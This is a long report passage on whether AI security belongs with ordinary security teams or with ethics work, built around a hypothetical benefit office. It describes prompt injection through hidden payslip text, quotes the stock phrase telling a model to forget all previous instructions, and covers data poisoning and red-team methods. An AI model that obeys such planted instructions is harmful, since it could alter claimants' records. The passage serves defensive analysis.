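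The method has five steps: govern, understand, adapt, reduce and demonstrate. The benefit office would first list its AI systems and decide who is responsible for each. It would then work out which threats apply and separate the controls it must run itself from those it must require from its supplier. It would add AI to the threat models, tests and supplier checks it already uses. It would reduce the damage a mistaken or manipulated model could do, mainly by limiting the model's data and permissions. Finally, it would collect evidence that these measures work.

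How much of the security work is new depends on how the office gets its model. If it rents a model that a supplier runs, it is still responsible for its own application, the documents it feeds in, the assistant's permissions, and monitoring. If it downloads a model and runs it, it must also check that nobody has tampered with the file and keep the system patched. If it trains or adapts a model, it is also responsible for the training data. OWASP AI Exchange says most of the controls organisations need will be familiar unless they train their own model. The case for keeping AI security inside ordinary security work is therefore strong for the office but much weaker for its supplier, who has to make the model itself resist attack.

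The *Critical AI Security Guidelines* from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, follow a similar plan. They group the traditional controls together so that organisations can easily bring AI systems into their existing security management. The Exchange and SANS worked together to align their guidance, so their agreement is not independent support for the approach.

### AI teams that skip ordinary practice

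In his keynote *AI is just software* at an OWASP conference in Lisbon, Rob van der Veer (2024), who founded the Exchange, offered two readings of the title. He said security staff could keep calm because they know how to handle software, or panic because people often make it badly.

His evidence came from Software Improvement Group, the consultancy he worked for, which keeps a benchmark of thousands of software systems. Most of the AI systems in it scored well below average for maintainability, meaning how easily programmers can understand and change the code. Automated tests made up only 2% of the code in the AI systems, against 43% in the benchmark. Van der Veer also described unprotected engineering environments and AI teams that could not go back to an earlier version. He blamed education and habit, saying that AI engineers learn to get a model working rather than to build a system that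 others will have to maintain. He advised organisations to mix AI engineers with software engineers and to follow ISO/IEC 5338, a standard for the whole life of an AI system.

Van der Veer was the lead author of that standard, and his employer sells advice on software quality. The figures, from a 2023 benchmark report, measure code quality, not how often attackers succeeded. They are still relevant to security, since programmers who lack tests will find it harder to fix a flaw without breaking something else. They suggest that AI engineers who work apart from other software engineers produce worse software. They are weaker evidence against a separate AI security team, because those engineers were building AI systems, not defending them.

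### Old and new controls for the payslip

The keynote included a close relative of the benefit office's altered payslip. A job applicant ended a letter with an instruction to forget all previous instructions and hire him, and the employer's language model read it along with the rest. The office's possible controls against such an attack can be sorted like this:

| Control | What the office would do | Old or new |
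|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Let the assistant read case records but not change them | Old |
| Separation of duties | Let the assistant propose an income figure, and have a caseworker approve it | Old |
| Logging | Record every change, the document behind it and who approved it | Old |
| Input segregation | Mark the payslip as untrusted material, apart from the office's instructions | New |
| Checks on input and output | Look for hidden instructions, and for proposed figures that do not match the visible payslip | Partly new |
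| Permissions that depend on the text | Switch off the assistant's editing tool while it reads an upload | New use of an old principle |

Access rights or separation of duties would have stopped the assistant from changing the record on its own, whatever the hidden text contained. Logging would have helped a supervisor find and reverse the change, but would not have prevented it. None of the three stops the model from following the hidden instructions, so the caseworker might still receive a draft with an income of zero and approve it in a hurry. Input segregation and better checks make that less likely.

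Van der Veer thinks input segregation helps only to some extent. Otherwise, he and the OWASP AI Exchange give much the same advice as David C, which is to limit what a manipulated model can do and sometimes to avoid using AI. The Exchange wants software outside the model to enforce those limits. For example, a case-record system could refuse a change that the model isn't allowed to make.

The most dependable controls on the list are therefore old ones, which supports leaving the work with the existing team. But the team still needs to learn enough to understand why marking the payslip as untrusted cannot replace those controls.

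### A proposal from 2023 and its progress

In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) made an early and careful proposal to extend existing security processes to AI. The report came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's cyber policy programme.

The participants thought AI flaws differed from other flaws. Besides the difficulty of testing and patching a model, they noted that some organisations retrain their models continually, so a flaw may be short-lived and an attack on one version may fail on the next. It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. Sunglasses may defeat a face-recognition system, but most people who wear them are not attacking it. The participants nevertheless thought that CVE numbers, severity scores and the usual process for reporting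 flaws to suppliers were broad enough for many AI flaws, and that the differences did not justify a separate set of processes. Musser and colleagues similarly preferred to adapt cybersecurity law rather than regulate AI security separately.

One of the workshop's organisers, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, had led the Microsoft and Harvard list of attacks, so cataloguing new kinds of attack does not commit anyone to supporting a new discipline. Another organiser, Jonathan Spring, co-wrote the CISA article, so the two publications are not independent. The workshop took place before assistants and agents based on language models were in wide use, so its participants had far less reason to consider what happens when a model that follows instructions hidden in text can also edit records.

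Since then, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the approach in two unfinished projects. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that sorts the aims of a security programme under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add considerations for AI to these aims. They assume that an organisation already has a security programme. They acknowledge that AI flaws tend to be harder to predict, diagnose and document than other flaws, and that some are inherent in the model or its data, but they treat this as a reason to adapt the programme rather than replace it.

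NIST took comments on this preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. It was still reviewing the comments late in the year, according to the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The new name follows a September 2026 executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The second project is more detailed. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53. An "overlay" adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) outlined an overlay for predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applicants. Its staff match known attacks on AI with controls in the catalogue, identify the controls an organisation should already have, and tailor the selection to how the system is used.

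The outline's 11 worked examples are all existing controls. NIST left their wording unchanged and added notes on applying them to AI. For one control, it also recommended when to scan for flaws, including after any significant change to the model. Five of the 11 belong to the standard set that NIST assumes the organisation already has in place, and the other six come from the rest of the catalogue. The note on "least privilege", the rule that users get only the access they need, extends the rule to AI agents and the software that trains models.

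These examples show that NIST can cover a good deal of AI security by adding notes to an old catalogue, but they don't show that the catalogue is complete. NIST asked reviewers whether it should add new controls. One of the notes also shows that reusing an old control can mean reusing an old assumption. It recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as security tools detect SQL injection. That may work for a predictive model, but it would be poor advice for a language model, for the reasons David C gives.

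The overlays are also late. NIST announced the project in August 2025, as Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the US fiscal year starting that October, then moved the target to between April and June 2026, with final versions in 2027. In early December 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered only the original concept paper and the January outline. Attacks on AI have kept changing during the delay. In November, NIST (2026) published a new draft of its list of these attacks, now focused on agents, but the outline relies on the 2025 edition. ETSI had finished its separate AI standard by January 2026, so fitting AI into a large catalogue may be slower.

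AI incident response is also developing within ordinary security work. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop for more than 400 people on how to handle AI incidents, both attacks and harm from misuse or malfunction. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating NIST's existing guide to cybersecurity incidents and possibly creating new resources for companies that develop models.

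### The comparison with cloud security

Cloud computing is an encouraging precedent for keeping AI security inside ordinary security work. When organisations began to rent computers and storage from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, their security staff no longer controlled the hardware, and one wrong setting could expose a database to the whole internet. Organisations generally gave these unfamiliar problems to their existing security teams, who learned the new tools and hired cloud specialists to join them. The provider protected the buildings and machines, while the customer looked after its own data, accounts and settings.

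An office that rents a model divides the work with its supplier in much the same way, but the supplier can promise less. A cloud provider can design its storage so that one customer cannot open another's files, and the customer can run a program to check whether a database is open to the public. A model's supplier cannot give a similar guarantee against prompt injection. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that protections for AI often cannot meet the standard that security staff expect of other software.

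Even the security boundary a team knows from cloud work may be in a different place when it uses a hosted model. Van der Veer pointed out in 2024 that a large hosted model usually runs on the vendor's machines, outside the customer's private part of the cloud. The customer's data has to leave that area, and the vendor's system has to decrypt it before the model can read it. Most of the practitioners he met did not know this. A team that relied on its cloud experience could therefore send applicants' bank statements outside its private cloud without intending to.

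AI security also differs from cloud security in what staff have to learn. Cloud security mostly required them to learn more about networks, accounts and settings, which they already worked with, whereas many defences against poisoned data rely on mathematics they had not used in their work. Cloud security is a good precedent for a benefit office that rents its model, but a poor one for a supplier that trains it.

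### When the existing team lacks the skill

The main objection to absorption is that a busy team will look after the systems it understands and neglect the rest. Musser and colleagues noted that a team may need machine learning expertise to notice some attacks, and that many security teams lack it. The neglect can then go unnoticed. If the fraud ring poisons the forgery detector with forty fake payslips, the team detects nothing and reports no AI incidents, so managers see no reason to spend money on preventing them. Musser and his co-authors favoured extending existing processes, but they warned organisations not to give AI work to existing security teams without additional training and resources.

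Supporters of keeping AI security within ordinary security work reply that an organisation can add the skill without adding a department. Van der Veer advises most security staff not to try to master the mathematics, because they risk becoming a "jack of all trades and master of none". He would teach AI engineers enough security to protect their own models, while security staff extend conventional controls and check on suppliers.

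Specialists who work among the developers can also catch problems early, when they are easier to fix. Musser and colleagues give the example of the functions that prepare images for a model. Most machine-learning libraries default to functions that leave the model open to manipulated images. Safer ones exist, but a model trained on images prepared in one way cannot easily switch to another without substantial retraining. A separate department that reviewed only finished models would find the problem too late for an easy fix. Musser and colleagues want organisations to support teams that specialise in attacks on machine learning, but with those teams involved at every stage of development.

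The reply shows that ordinary security teams can absorb AI security, but not that organisations will pay for it. A course does little good if the person who takes it returns to a full workload. The benefit office could make one member of its security team responsible for the assistant, give that person a day a week for the work, and have them regularly test it with payslips containing hidden text. This would cost much less than a separate department and would probably have caught the first failure. It would not reveal whether someone had poisoned the supplier's training data, so the office would still depend on the supplier having people who could find out.

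## The case for joining security with ethical and social work

A tester who uploads payslips with hidden text will not notice that the benefit office's assistant wrongly flags handwritten ones, or that the new identity check turns honest people away. Some researchers and companies therefore want security staff to work with the people who look for ethical and social harm, since each group has methods the other lacks. People who work on AI ethics have borrowed security procedures, and some security researchers have begun to ask whose security they protect.

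### Security procedures for harm without an attacker

*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) proposed that AI developers handle unfairness much as software companies handle security flaws. Galinkin, who worked for the security company Rapid7, thought the usual tools of AI ethics were inadequate. Developers can measure whether a system treats different groups alike, but the right measure depends on the problem, and some of the calculations would take impractically long. They can also use software that explains a model's decisions, but researchers have shown that a developer can keep a biased model and make its explanations look unbiased.

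Security engineers had faced a similar difficulty. When Galinkin wrote, proving that a program would always behave as intended often took more work than writing it, so most companies never tried. They accepted that some flaws would remain and focused on reducing them, detecting attacks and responding quickly.

Galinkin recommends the same approach for AI, in a cycle of five steps. In planning and review, developers study earlier problems and decide how people will manage if the system has to go offline. In the design review, they trace how data moves through the whole system and which actions follow automatically from the model's output. In harm modelling, which extends threat modelling, they list the ways users could hurt each other through the system and the ways the system itself could hurt users, for instance by distributing money unfairly or reinforcing a group's low standing. In penetration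 testing, a trusted team attacks the finished system and checks it for unfair results. In incident response, the developers limit the damage from a harm that got through, find its cause and fix it. They then return to planning, where they may decide not to use AI at all.

Galinkin's proposal rests on an analogy, and he did not test the proposal on a working project. It also depends on assumptions that he calls strong. Someone must be able to identify a harm and, with enough care, resolve it. The organisation must want to do so and have people with the skills, which he says most organisations lack. In a survey he cites, only three of 28 organisations assessed the security of their machine-learning systems, and looking for unfairness would add to that work.

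### Whose security, and against what

In *Entanglements and Exploits*, Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) discuss social media, where an attacker can target a community through the way people use a platform as well as through its software. They argue that older security frameworks focus on protecting a state or a computer system with clear boundaries. They propose "sociotechnical security", which also covers the communities that take part in a system and the threats that arise from how its users interact.

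Suppose the benefit office has an online form for reporting suspected fraud, and the assistant gives extra scrutiny to any claimant who has been reported. A hostile group submits hundreds of false reports about families in one neighbourhood, using the form in the ordinary way, without breaking into any system or stealing anything. The office's list of assets, which covers the records, the money, the model and the service, gives a security engineer little reason to look for this attack. If the list also included claimants' freedom from harassment, the engineer would have a reason to look, and would probably suggest familiar controls such as limiting how much weight an anonymous report carries.

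Who draws up the list also matters. In *Who Are "We"?*, Shostack (2025) compares the threat-modelling techniques open to a system's creators with those open to outsiders, such as researchers, consumers choosing between products, and people analysing a system that a government is introducing. Outsiders have different information, skills and choices. Unlike the office, a local advice centre cannot read the supplier's design documents or change the assistant's permissions. But its staff know which of their clients have no passport, which the office may not know.

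### The benefit office from both sides

The table takes the office through Galinkin's five steps and then through the four dimensions of responsible innovation.

| Step | What the office would do | What it would probably find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and review | Plan how to work without the assistant | Whether caseworkers could still process every claim by hand | Whether the office wants faster payments or fewer staff |
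| Design review | Trace how an upload becomes a decision | The assistant can change a record before anyone approves the change | Applicants who have nothing to upload |
| Harm modelling | Ask staff how an attacker, or the system itself, could hurt people | Hidden text, theft of the model and perhaps wrongful flagging | Harm that no member of staff has come across |
| Penetration testing | Submit hidden text, forgeries and genuine payslips of different kinds | The altered record, and more flags on handwritten payslips | People who give up before they submit a claim |
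| Incident response | Trace the cause of a reported harm and reopen the affected cases | Which claimants lost money, and why | Harm that nobody reports |
| Anticipation | Ask "what if" questions before buying the assistant or the identity check | An applicant without a passport could have no way to claim | Whether hidden text really works on this model |
| Reflexivity | Ask why managers count forgeries but not abandoned claims | The office's figures make strict checks look better than they are | Which forgeries still get through |
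| Inclusion | Talk to applicants and the advice centre | Who lacks documents, and whose employers write payslips by hand | Attacks that applicants cannot see, such as poisoned training data |
| Responsiveness | Delay the identity check until there is another way to prove identity | Whether managers will change a plan they have already paid for | Whether forgers can exploit the other way |

The first five steps are better at producing results that can be checked. A tester can give the supplier a payslip that changes a record, or a count of flags on typed and handwritten payslips, and the supplier can repeat the test after a fix. Testers get no such result from talking to the advice centre, but they can learn what to test. A tester who has never seen a handwritten payslip is unlikely to include one.

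The gap in the security procedure comes mostly from who takes part. Galinkin wants harm modelling to involve people from throughout the organisation and to cover harm to outsiders, but the steps do not require anyone to consult those outsiders.

### When a protection does the harm

The identity check's failure is the hardest of the four for a security team to see, because the people it shuts out cannot make a claim and so do not appear in the case records.

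Suppose that 10,000 people apply in a year, 200 of them with forged papers, and that the check stops 150 of the forgers. The security team can report that it has stopped three-quarters of forged applications. If 3% of the 9,800 honest applicants have neither a passport nor a driving licence, the check also stops 294 people who are entitled to claim, almost two for each forger it stops. The office then asks the advice centre what papers its clients do have, and adds a second route that relies on a landlord's confirmation and council records. Testers try to cheat the new route and estimate that it would let 30 of the forgers back in, while 270 honest applicants could claim again. These numbers are invented, but the office needs to know how many forgers and how many honest applicants each design would stop, and finding out takes both security testing and work with groups such as the advice centre.

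Galinkin gives a similar example from computer security. A widely used dataset for training malware detectors records many features of each program, including the language of the computer it was built on. Developers might notice that Chinese appears often in the malicious programs, treat it as a warning sign and restrict access to Chinese-language websites. Chinese-speaking users would then have trouble reaching legitimate sites or running legitimate software. Galinkin accepts that an organisation might still judge the detector worth using, but wants the organisation to identify the harm before deciding.

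Protections inside a model can also affect people unequally. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a trained model, usually by adding random noise during training. This makes it harder for an attacker to work out whether a particular applicant's payslip was in the training data. But the model has few handwritten payslips to learn from, so the noise can reduce its accuracy on them much more than on typed ones. Training a model to resist manipulated documents could also make it less accurate on handwritten payslips, if it learned to treat unusual documents as manipulated. An average accuracy figure can hide both effects, so the office would need the supplier to report error rates separately for typed and handwritten payslips, before and after adding the protection.

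Ethical measures can also weaken security. Galinkin warns that explanations of a model's decisions may expose personal information from its training data. Explaining why the assistant marked a payslip as suspicious would help an honest applicant appeal, but it would also help a forger make a better fake next time. If the ethics and security teams worked separately, one might insist on full explanations and the other might forbid them. Together they might agree to tell applicants which document caused the problem and let a caseworker discuss the details.

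Fichtner, Pieters and Texeira, in *Cybersecurity as a Politikum*, treat such choices as political. People often use security to argue for or against access rights that matter to others, and researchers have paid less attention to where the security requirements came from. At the benefit office, somebody classed stopping forgeries as a security requirement and letting honest people claim as customer service, which settled much of the argument before any engineer started work.

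### One red team for both kinds of failure

The best-documented example of joint practice is Microsoft's AI red team, which the company set up in 2018 mainly to look for traditional security flaws and to trick older kinds of machine-learning model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The team still tested security, but it increasingly looked for what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as hate speech, stereotypes and content that encourages self-harm.

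The team describes each test under the same headings: system, actor, methods, weakness and impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm, so testers can record both kinds of failure in one format. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer to an innocent user is probably worse than the same answer to someone who tricked the model into giving it. They say most research on AI safety has concentrated on people who try to trick the model.

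Three of the team's cases show the range of its work. In a video-processing application, the team found an outdated component that would have let an attacker use a malicious file to reach the service's internal resources. The flaw was of a well-known kind, and the developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. To test an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. To test chatbots, testers played users who were grieving or who spoke of harming themselves. The team is writing guidelines for these chatbot tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on how to tell an acceptable reply from a risky one.

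The second and third cases were harder to judge than the first. Testers can usually reproduce a security flaw, explain it and say how serious it is. When a model gives an answer that seems harmful, they may not know what caused it or how often it would recur, and people may disagree about whether it was harmful. The red team therefore needs a detailed policy on what counts as harm, which it develops with the company's Office of Responsible AI. It also relies on outside specialists for subjects such as medicine, where neither its members nor another AI model can judge the answers reliably.

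Bullwinkel and colleagues show that one team can do both kinds of testing across many products. They do not show that a joint team finds more flaws than two separate teams would, because they neither report how many flaws they found nor compare the two arrangements. They published four of the pictures from the gender test but not the totals. The red team identifies problems but leaves the product teams to fix them.

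A company could also point to its red team as proof that it has dealt with every kind of risk. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) reviewed cases from industry and the research literature and concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for everything verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. The benefit office could run a reasonable version of Microsoft's gender test in an afternoon by uploading the same wage details on fifty typed and fifty handwritten payslips and counting how many of each are flagged, but the test would miss people who never got as far as uploading a payslip.

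### Letting outsiders report unfairness

Software companies also learn about flaws from outsiders. Many publish an address for reports, and some pay for them through a "bug bounty". In 2021 Twitter extended the idea to unfairness with its first algorithmic bias bounty challenge. Galinkin cites the challenge as a model for tests companies could run on their own systems.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a permanent system along these lines in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Software security has established procedures for a finder and a supplier to agree how to fix and publish a vulnerability, but people who find other flaws in AI have had to improvise. Among other additions, Cattell and colleagues suggest an independent panel to settle disputes. It would have many to settle, because a supplier can more easily argue that its model's treatment of handwritten payslips is reasonable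 caution than deny that a stranger has read its database.

Companies' policies suggest that they do draw the line there. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors accept reports of vulnerabilities. They found that 36% had no public channel and that only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among the policies that did mention them, the treatment varied with the type of problem:

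| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Made-up answers ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Some vendors that excluded a problem said it had no measurable effect on security, could not be reproduced consistently or could not be fixed directly. Google sends many reports of abuse to a separate programme, so exclusion from one channel does not always mean that a company ignores the problem. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Journalists, users and researchers submit incidents to the database, so it probably overrepresents visible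 harms. Even so, vendors' reporting channels are most restrictive for the kind of problem that the public reports most.

The newest attempt to widen reporting channels is a free tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies often had to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

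Their tool accepts reports of any flaw, whether or not it involves an attacker. The person reporting first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to submit as evidence. These answers determine the remaining questions, and only six fields are compulsory. The person can then send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. A researcher who discovered the hidden-text attack and an advice worker who noticed the wrongful flagging could use the same form.

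Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The designers changed confusing terms after security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found. Most of the people consulted came from AI companies, universities and organisations that handle reports, mainly in North America and Europe. People subject to AI decisions were not among the groups consulted. Even if an advice worker would find the form easier to fill in than its predecessors, they may not know it exists. Ghosh helped write both this proposal and the 2024 one, so they are not independent arguments for broader reporting.

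### Responsible innovation among security researchers

Attempts to bring responsible innovation into security work have been received politely but with little enthusiasm. *Engaging Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises in Responsible Innovation* (Flick, Fisk and Ogoh, 2020) describes an effort to interest small British cyber security firms. The researchers planned five workshops, three of them online, where companies would develop a shared plan for responsible innovation. The first invitation, written in academic style, got no response. Advisers told the researchers to drop the term "RRI" as jargon and to avoid sounding like academics scolding the companies. A friendlier version attracted interest but no commitments, and an offer of free "innovation consulting" did little better.

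The researchers then went to the industry's own talks and networking events, offered each firm two short workshops on its own premises, and spoke mainly about trust and ethics. Four firms took part, in eight workshops. People in the industry already argued about when to publish a vulnerability and whether to pay for reports, so the subject was not the obstacle. But firms did not want to discuss their methods in front of competitors, and some wanted protection for confidential information beyond the university's standard consent forms. Flick and colleagues describe how they recruited the firms but not whether any of them changed a product afterwards, and four volunteer firms are too few to represent the industry.

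*The 'urgencies' of implementing an RRI approach in EU-funded law enforcement technology* (Aidinlis, 2024) describes DARLENE, a project that ran from 2020 to 2023 and developed smart glasses that use AI to show police officers information about the scene in front of them. Aidinlis was one of the people responsible for the project's ethical and social side. "Security research" in European Union funding covers policing and border control, so the paper provides evidence about engineers working under secrecy and time pressure rather than about protecting computer systems.

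Many of the difficulties were about money and time. The budget for responsible innovation went to a few partners, while engineers whose help was essential had no paid hours for it. Some treated the ethics and data protection assessment as a form to complete and at first gave superficial answers. Some also resisted privacy measures that limited their design choices. Police officers had little time to take part, and secrecy restricted what the project could discuss with the public.

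The project still produced two changes in the technology. Aidinlis and his colleagues wanted the glasses to process data themselves wherever possible, to limit how much personal information they shared, and the engineers found that this also made the system simpler. The second change was to the pictures used to train the software to recognise violence. Men of colour were heavily over-represented in some of the available datasets, which created a risk of bias. There was also a technical problem, because objects or other people often hid part of a figure. The team addressed both problems by using software to replace figures in the pictures. In some cases the resulting system also recognised violence more accurately.

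This is one participant's account of his own work, and in both successes the ethical choice was also good engineering. Aidinlis says he and his colleagues deliberately looked for such overlaps to give the engineers a reason to cooperate. That was probably sensible, but it means the project offers little evidence about what happens when the fairer design is slower, more expensive or less accurate.

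Academic security conferences can require researchers to consider the ethics of their work. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* reports that from 2026 the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference, requires every submission to include an analysis of who the research could affect and how. Papers without an acceptable analysis may not be published. Paschal Amusuo, who co-wrote a guide to the new rules, admitted that he and many other researchers used to consider risks only when writing up their results. He expects the rules to make researchers consider risks while planning their work.

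The rules cover harm from research, such as the harm from publishing an attack before anyone can defend against it. They do not require a researcher who designs a better identity check to find out who would fail it, although a conscientious analysis could include that. University ethics committees may not ask about this either. *Cybersecurity research and society* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on research ethics in Australia, concludes that the usual reviews deal inconsistently with the social effects of security research. It recommends changing the committees' membership so that they have the expertise to examine those effects.

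### Unfairness that is not a bug

A bug is a difference between what a system does and what its makers meant it to do. Wrongful flagging of handwritten payslips fits this description fairly well, because the supplier meant to detect forgeries and can train the model on more examples. But suppose the office accepts only payslips as proof of income, and some applicants do cleaning or building work for cash. If the assistant applies this rule correctly, there is no attacker and no malfunction for a tester to report. The unfairness comes from the labour market and the office's own rule. Critics of borrowing from security say that much of the unfairness in AI is structural in this way, and that a procedure for finding and fixing faults will lead people to fix small problems while neglecting the larger structural one.

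Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* supports this criticism with a literature review, which found four common barriers to responsible AI. People believe that technology is neutral, those who see a problem lack the power to act on it, the work passes through so many hands that each person thinks it is someone else's job, and the organisation's culture does not value responsibility. One study in the review found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist but were unable to address them. Some kept quiet for fear of losing their job or visa.

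Ruster then uses a scheme by other researchers that sorts the places where people can intervene in a system into four zones. For the benefit office, they might look like this:

| Zone | An example of a change |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Raise the score at which the assistant marks a payslip as suspicious |
| Process | Have a second caseworker check every flagged claim |
| Pathway, meaning rules and incentives | Stop judging caseworkers by the number of claims they close |
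| Purpose | Decide that paying every eligible person matters as much as stopping fraud |

Changes of purpose are the hardest to make and can have the largest effect. The barriers occur in all four zones, but technical approaches address only parameters and process. Ruster counts checklists, audits and impact assessments as technical approaches, along with software. Ruster argues for keeping these approaches and adding social and organisational measures.

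The best reply is that security engineering, done properly, also does more than repair bugs. Its main answer to prompt injection is to change what an assistant may do, or not to use one, and Galinkin's cycle can also end in a decision not to use AI. In the office, harm modelling could record that people paid in cash cannot prove their income, and name a manager who must either change the rule or accept the harm in writing. The record would not make the rule fair, but it would show that the manager had been told about the harm.

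This answers the claim that security methods need an adversary, but it is less convincing about power. Galinkin assumes an organisation that wants to find and remove harm, but the engineers in Ruster's review had already found it. An office that judges its managers by how much fraud they prevent can fill in the harm model, accept every risk in it and change nothing. The smaller faults are still worth repairing in the meantime. An applicant whose handwritten payslip is no longer wrongly flagged gets the money sooner, even if the cleaner paid in cash still gets nothing.

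## The case against letting security stand in for safety and ethics

Some researchers and campaigners want firm limits on what "security" means. They think security work is valuable but covers only a narrow question, roughly whether an attacker can make a system do what its owner forbids. If a benefit office's AI assistant withstood a month of attacks, the office could tell applicants that the assistant was secure, but not that it was safe or fair.

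### Accidents and attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain, and AI security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, for instance, counts malicious use of AI as a safety problem.

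They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that it matches. A toy checksum might add up the digits. Alice sends an income of 1,240 with the checksum 7. If noise turns the 2 into a 7, Bob receives 1,740, whose digits add up to 12, so he knows there was an error. Real checksums use a better calculation, but anyone can perform it, so they don't stop a deliberate change. In the toy example, an attacker called Eve can replace both the income and the checksum with 0 without Bob noticing.

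To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code. This is also a short value calculated from the message, but calculating it requires a secret key that only Alice and Bob have. Eve can still change the income, but she cannot produce a matching code. Lin and colleagues conclude that accidents and attacks call for different "toolboxes".

The example makes the toolboxes look more separate than they are, because a message authentication code also reveals accidental changes. It better shows that neither code lets Bob check whether the income was right when Alice sent it. If she misread the payslip, he receives the wrong figure even when the message arrives unchanged. The assistant's wrongful flags are also wrong before they are sent, so protecting them on their way to the case record does not make them fairer.

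Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe the difference mathematically. People working on safety often try to minimise a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong it is, over the cases it will ordinarily meet. People working on security try to minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause:

safety: minimise the average loss over ordinary cases

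security: minimise the maximum loss over the cases an attacker can create

Security and safety can favour different models. Suppose the supplier offers the office two versions of its document reader. Version A misreads one ordinary payslip in 1,000, but one trick with hidden text works on it every time. Version B misreads ten in 1,000, but the best trick anyone has found works on it only one time in 20. An office that looked only at the security results would choose B and misread ten times as many honest applicants' payslips. These figures are invented, and a supplier may be able to improve both results at once, but the office would need to ask for both results to know whether it faced a trade-off.

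### Two companies' definitions

Software companies agree on the core of AI security but not on where accountability belongs. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), written by employees of the open-source software company Red Hat, defines AI security as protection from technical threats, unauthorised access and attacks. It defines AI safety as ensuring that a system does not unintentionally harm users, society or the environment, and counts bias as a safety issue. Its definition of security leaves out accountability, which it treats as a governance problem, and it criticises many corporate ethics programmes for providing little of it.

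In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) put accountability first in their definition of AI security, ahead of protection from unauthorised use and other attacks. They reason that agents act with permissions borrowed from people, so people must be able to follow, audit and control what agents do. In their framework, safety concerns whether AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently.

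The two companies seem to mean different things by "accountability". A log of the assistant's changes provides accountability in Cisco's sense, but it does not oblige anyone to explain a change to the applicant or pay back the money. If the office made its security team responsible for "accountability", managers could easily assume the team was also handling complaints.

Cisco's framework also shows how a broad definition can narrow in practice. It defines safety to include fairness and ethics, but its safety section lists 25 categories, mostly of harmful content that users might enter or a model might produce. This list suits a chatbot better than a system that decides whose payslips to flag as suspicious.

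### Singhal's three contrasts

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that much of what AI companies call safety is really security. Singhal's evidence is the frontier safety frameworks in which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta state which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards they would then apply. The companies choose the risks, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. Singhal's "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its makers have trained good judgement into its most visible part, the model. A model can refuse a harmful request it recognises, but it cannot establish why an organisation deployed it or what happens to its output.

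Singhal separates safety from security in three ways, the first being their reference, or what each is measured against. An international guide for writers of safety standards defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Computer scientists often formalise security as enforcing a policy that separates permitted from forbidden states, and the system's owner writes that policy. For example, the office's identity check enforces the office's policy perfectly, but the policy does not determine whether it is tolerable to turn away hundreds of honest people to stop 150 forgers.

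The contrast is less clear in other cases. Governments can impose security requirements on an owner, as the US Congress did with makers of medical devices in 2022. Society also doesn't publish a tolerable number of wrongful flags, so a regulator, a court or the office itself has to choose one. The contrast is therefore about who has the right to choose. An office that let its supplier decide how many wrongful flags were acceptable would fail Singhal's test even if it called the decision "safety".

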